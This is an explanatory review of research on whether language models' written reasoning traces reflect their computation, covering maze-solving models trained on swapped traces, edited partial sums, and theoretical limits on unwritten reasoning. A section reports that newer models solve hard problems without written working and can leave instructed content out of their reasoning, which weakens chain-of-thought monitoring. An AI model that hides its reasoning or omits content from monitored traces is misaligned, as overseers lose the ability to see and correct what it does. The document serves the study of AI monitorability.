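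*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a similar contrast in four small open models. They were poor at noticing their own errors while they wrote, but expressions of uncertainty that the researchers inserted steered them away from wrong paths. The models also had trouble correcting errors, fixing fewer than 40% of them even when told where they were.

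Rising accuracy within a trace is weaker evidence that reconsidering helps. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's traces about every 1,000 tokens and forced the model to answer 100 times at each point. In successful traces, the chance of a correct answer generally rose along the trace, with occasional reversals. But a trace that ends in a correct answer is likely to show a rise somewhere, and the text between two cuts contains ordinary calculation as well as reflection.

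The newer models that Guo and colleagues tested all improved on their first answers to the rebus puzzles, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. They corrected between 3.1% and 22.8% of wrong first answers and changed up to 11.1% of right ones to wrong ones. Qwen 3.8 Max, the strongest model overall, also corrected the largest share of its wrong first answers. These figures cover only the traces in which both a first and a final answer could be identified, which can be an unusual sample. Doubao 2.1 Pro, for example, was right in 86.4% of these cases but solved only 41.2% of all the puzzles. The recorded traces for two OpenAI models averaged about 105 and 154 characters per puzzle, so they probably omit some of the reasoning and may omit some changes of answer.

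## Can reasoning and its written trace come apart?

Researchers can't inspect everything a finished large model learned from, so they can only guess how the words in its traces acquired their role. If they train a small model from scratch, they can choose every trace it sees. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics* and found that a model can benefit from writing traces that have nothing to do with the problem. Recent tests of large models show the opposite separation, in which a model solves a hard problem without writing any steps.

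### A search with checkable steps

The small models had to find a path through a maze, a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls. A plan counts as correct if each move leads to a neighbouring free cell and the last move reaches the goal, even if a shorter route exists.

The training traces came from A* ("A star"), a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It gives each cell n on the open list a score:

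f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is the distance from n to the goal if there were no walls. A* repeatedly moves the cell with the lowest score from the open list to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it selects the goal. Every operation leaves a short record. For example, "create 4 5 c3 c6" means that A* has added the cell at (4, 5), which is three steps from the start and an estimated six from the goal.

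A program can check these records because they have exact meanings. Valmeekam and colleagues' program replays a model's trace and rejects it if, for instance, it enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the open list or never reaches the goal. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different plan from the one the model gives. Nobody can run an equivalent check on R1's traces, because they are written in ordinary sentences, which don't have fixed rules like these.

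The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and each was trained from random weights on 500,000 mazes with their traces and plans. One trained on loop-free mazes made with Wilson's algorithm. Another trained on cave-like mazes with loops, in the style of the earlier Searchformer project. On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the Wilson model gave a correct plan 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those plans came with a valid trace. The cave model's figures were 56.2% and 81.1%, so almost a fifth of its correct plans followed an invalid trace.

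Correct solutions were less likely to have valid traces on longer searches. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. The model solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of those solutions had valid traces. It solved only 16.2% of mazes whose A* traces had 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8% of those solutions had valid traces. They conclude that the model had learned the style of the algorithm without its underlying mechanisms.

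That conclusion is too strong, because a single wrong operation makes the whole trace invalid. If an operation takes five tokens, a trace of 4,250 tokens contains about 850 of them. If each is independently correct with probability p, the whole trace is valid with probability p⁸⁵⁰, which is 0.518 when p is about 0.9992. A model could carry out more than 99.9% of the operations correctly and still write an invalid trace almost half the time.

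### Traces from the wrong maze

The swapped traces are a much better test. Valmeekam and colleagues kept the mazes and the correct plans but shuffled the traces, so a training example might contain one maze, a search through an unrelated maze, and the correct plan for the first. These traces had the right format but no information about the problem. For comparison, they trained another model on Wilson mazes and plans without traces. The table shows the percentage of correct plans on 1,000 new mazes of each kind.

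| Training | Wilson (no loops) | Kruskal (no loops) | Depth-first (no loops) | Drunkard's Walk (loops) | Searchformer style (loops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style mazes, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
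| Searchformer-style mazes, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and often better, even though none of their correct plans had a valid trace. For models trained on Searchformer-style mazes, one of the largest gaps (32.9 percentage points) was on that same kind of maze, although Valmeekam and colleagues stress the advantage on unfamiliar ones. Models trained on Wilson mazes did poorly on mazes with loops, whether they had learned from correct or swapped traces.

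The comparison shows that traces helped, but not how. They may help while the model is running. Each token of the trace has its own hidden states, which can draw on the description of the maze through attention, so even a long irrelevant trace could give the model more computation for working out the path. Traces could also help during training, because a model that learns to predict searches through any maze may learn about coordinates and neighbouring cells. The model without traces lacked both advantages. Making a swapped model give its plan immediately would help to distinguish the two effects. Kambhampati and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Valmeekam's, speculate that the tokens provide a scaffold that lets the model fit itself to the solutions.

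Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of swapped traces in a smaller training set. A small share reduced accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share grew and eventually matched or exceeded the result with correct traces. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. The dip may also mean that the model trained on correct traces was using their content. A few wrong traces would harm a model that learns to take the plan from its trace, whereas a model trained only on wrong traces has to learn to find the path from the maze itself. If so, the two models reach similar accuracy by different methods, and the success of the model trained on wrong traces is weak evidence about whether the model trained on correct ones depends on its trace.

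Reinforcement learning weakened the connection between trace and plan in one model. Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded the models for correct plans, whatever their traces contained. The model trained on correct Searchformer-style traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on familiar mazes, but the share of its correct plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. As a share of all test mazes, correct plans with invalid traces rose from about 11% to 50%. In the Wilson model, validity stayed at around 98% on familiar mazes while accuracy rose by almost ten points, so this kind of reward doesn't always make traces less valid.

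Trace length was also an unreliable guide to difficulty, matching the difficulty of the search only where the model had seen similar examples. The rank correlation between the lengths of the Wilson model's traces and those of A* was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes.

### From maze solvers to large models

Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, on the same three kinds of data and report largely consistent results. They also cite similar results for question answering. A large pretrained model can therefore benefit from training on irrelevant or wrong traces, so a rise in accuracy after such training isn't evidence that the content of the traces caused it.

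The traces of models such as R1 may still be relevant to their problems. Because the maze models' training data was shuffled, making a trace fit the maze brought no benefit in training, whereas R1's reward for correct answers could favour correct intermediate results. Pretraining data also includes numbers and words used with their usual meanings in a huge variety of texts, while the maze models' data included "create" and "close" only in search records. Editing experiments give direct evidence of this difference. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies of a partial sum in GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the next result changed to match every time, which would not happen if the number were only filler.

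*Beyond Semantics* also sets a demanding standard for meaning by assuming that if the tokens were meaningful, correct answers would always come from valid traces. People sometimes write an incorrect line, notice the right answer anyway and never fix the line, but that doesn't make their other notes less meaningful. An occasional mismatch shows that the answer could have come from another source. The swapped models give more reason to doubt that traces are meaningful, because their traces were invalid every time.

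### Hard problems without written working

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well models reason without writing anything down, and describes its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out a solution. The models AISI had tested earlier managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. These times measure how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model took or how many steps it used.

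A coder would find no planning, computing or checking in such a response, although the model must have done something to get the answer. This is the clearest case of reasoning without a trace. If Astra can solve a problem without written working, then when it does write out working for that problem, we can't tell from this ability alone whether it used the working to reach the answer or reached the answer in another way.

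This also affects the methods from earlier sections. Forced answering makes a model respond immediately, and a model that can do more within its hidden states will more often respond correctly. Estimates of when a model commits to an answer will then shift earlier in the trace, even for a model that would normally work through the problem in writing. *Reasoning Theater* relied on the difference between easy and hard benchmarks, which will also depend on when the researchers tested the model, because a problem that once required written steps may no longer require them.

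AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models omit things in ordinary use. When a coder finds no sentences of a given type, the cause can be the prompt as well as the way the model solved the problem. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the technical report, *Evidence and Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

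### Why better prediction reduces the need for text

A study from OpenAI connects this ability to how well a model predicts text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by models. They found that models reason better without a trace when the base model, the one that has only learned to predict text, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text of N tokens:

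perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ)).

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every such token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, and at 1/2 it would be 2.

Pretraining may teach models to reason without writing out the steps, because human writing often leaves out intermediate steps. A textbook may give the product of two numbers or the solution to an equation without showing how the author got it, and a model that can work out the result internally will predict the next token better. Models would therefore start learning to reason without text long before developers train them to write traces.

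draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence and reports a strong correlation between perplexity and later performance without a trace. The post goes further and treats lower perplexity as a reliable cause of the improvement. That may be right, but base models with lower perplexity tend also to be larger and to have trained on more text, so the correlation doesn't isolate prediction from the other things that improve along with it.

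Architecture can add to the effect, as both the OpenAI study and draganover point out. Draganover's example is GPT-6 Astra, which is reportedly a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes its hidden states through some layers more than once, so it can take more dependent steps before it writes a token. But if the depth of OpenAI's models has no more than doubled since GPT-4, as the chief scientist's remark implies, greater depth is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, and newer models probably also use their depth better. They might recall more intermediate results, or do in parallel what a person would do in sequence.

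Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable, but they call performance without a trace an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. It is also an imperfect proxy for how well a trace describes the computation, because a model that could solve a problem without its trace might still use it, just as a person who can add two numbers mentally may prefer to write them down.

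### Should anyone call the tokens thoughts?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue against calling intermediate tokens thoughts or reasoning traces. They consider these names wishful and poorly supported by evidence. They also think the names give users false confidence in the answers and lead researchers towards unproductive questions. One of their examples is Searchformer, whose developers claimed that it had become "more optimal" than A* because it wrote shorter search traces. A* already guarantees the shortest path under the right conditions, so a shorter trace can't make a model better than optimal. The claim makes sense only if one treats the trace as a record of a search the model actually carried out.

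Their position is narrower than the title of their paper suggests. They object only to treating the tokens as something a user can interpret, and they aren't asking whether models reason as people do. They explicitly exempt research on how the tokens help the model, and give *Thought Anchors* as an example. They also exempt tool calls, which must have a meaning outside the model because another program has to act on them.

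They want the solution to follow logically from the question and the tokens, and don't think it is enough for the tokens to shift the model's probabilities for what comes next. This contrast is hard to maintain, because everything a model reads affects its output by shifting those probabilities. If a model writes 1,410 and then correctly adds it to 282, the written number has shifted the probabilities of the following tokens because the model used it as 1,410. The useful distinction is whether the shift follows from what the tokens mean.

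Wang's *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* raises a different objection, that the reasoning takes place in the hidden states. Someone could accept this and still hope that the trace summarizes the reasoning well, or accept Kambhampati and colleagues' warning without having a view on where the reasoning takes place. Wang is clearly right about problems that a model can solve without writing, since there is no text in which the reasoning could have happened. For longer problems, the choice between hidden states and text is partly artificial. The hidden states produce each token, and the tokens then determine the next hidden states, so a result may exist in both forms at different points in the same calculation.

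Much of this dispute is about what to call the trace. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer the neutral term "derivational trace", but changing the name wouldn't show whether a particular sentence affected the answer or described a process that took place. Labels can still matter in practice, because a coder who writes "expresses confirmation" will more easily remember that the process is unproven than one who writes "verification".

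### When a task is too long for the hidden states

The best general reason to take traces seriously is the necessity argument, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and METR both use in some form. It starts from the limit Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated on how many operations a model can do in a row, each depending on the one before, without writing anything. If a task requires more of these operations than the limit allows and the model still completes it, the model must have passed at least one intermediate result through the text.

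The same reasoning gives a minimum for how much text the model needs. If k tokens carry results forward, they divide the work into k + 1 stretches of at most d operations each. Therefore

N ≤ (k + 1)d, or k ≥ N/d − 1.

With the bound of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, a task with 50,000 dependent operations would require k to be at least 3.3, so the model would need at least four tokens. It might need far more in practice, because it may be able to use only a fraction of its full depth, and one token carries little information. But the guaranteed minimum is tiny compared with a trace of several thousand tokens. The argument can therefore show that some of the text matters, but not whether most of it does.

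It also requires knowing that a task needs N steps in a row, and a familiar method may use more steps than the task needs. A* may take hundreds of operations to get through a maze, yet the swapped models found paths without writing any of them. In principle, a computer needs only ten rounds to find out which cells in the 900-cell grid are connected. It starts with the pairs of cells that are one step apart. In each round, it joins any two cells that both have a known connection to the same third cell, which doubles the length of the paths covered. After ten rounds, it has covered paths of up to 1,024 steps, which is longer than any path in the grid needs to be. Each round involves a vast number of comparisons, and nothing suggests that the small models work this way. The example shows only that a problem may not require a long sequential search, even if a familiar method uses one.

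For this reason, behavioural tests are often more informative than a theoretical limit. If a model fails whenever it can't write and succeeds when it can, it probably needs the extra tokens for something. METR's experiment with hard clues, described earlier, relied on the model having such a need.

### Information without ordinary meaning

Even when information has to pass through a trace, a reader may not be able to get it from the words. The necessity argument is about passing results from one run of the model to a later one, and any tokens the later run can tell apart will work. The program from the first section, which adds ten to every Catalan number it writes, depends on its list as much as an ordinary program does, but someone who read the list literally would get every number wrong.

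A trace can also carry information in a property of the text other than its meaning. Suppose a model has to count 30 objects in a description and writes one sentence about each. It might use attention to get the total from the number of sentences, even if several of them describe the wrong object. If it did, deleting ten sentences would change its answer to 20. This would show that the trace was necessary and influenced the answer, but a coder who labelled the sentences "identifying objects" would be wrong about what they contributed.

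To show that words carry their ordinary meaning, researchers have to change the meaning and predict the result. Kang and colleagues did this for numbers by editing partial sums. A private code or a count of sentences would be very unlikely to produce a next result that exactly matches the edited number. The edits therefore support the view that those numbers carry their ordinary meaning in that model's additions, and similar tests could show whether the same is true in other tasks.

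Such tests are harder to design for words like "therefore" or "let me verify", because it isn't clear how changing their meaning should change the answer. Showing that a step is necessary also supports some labels less than others. A computing step may produce a result that later steps need, while a check that confirms an earlier result only repeats what is already in the text.
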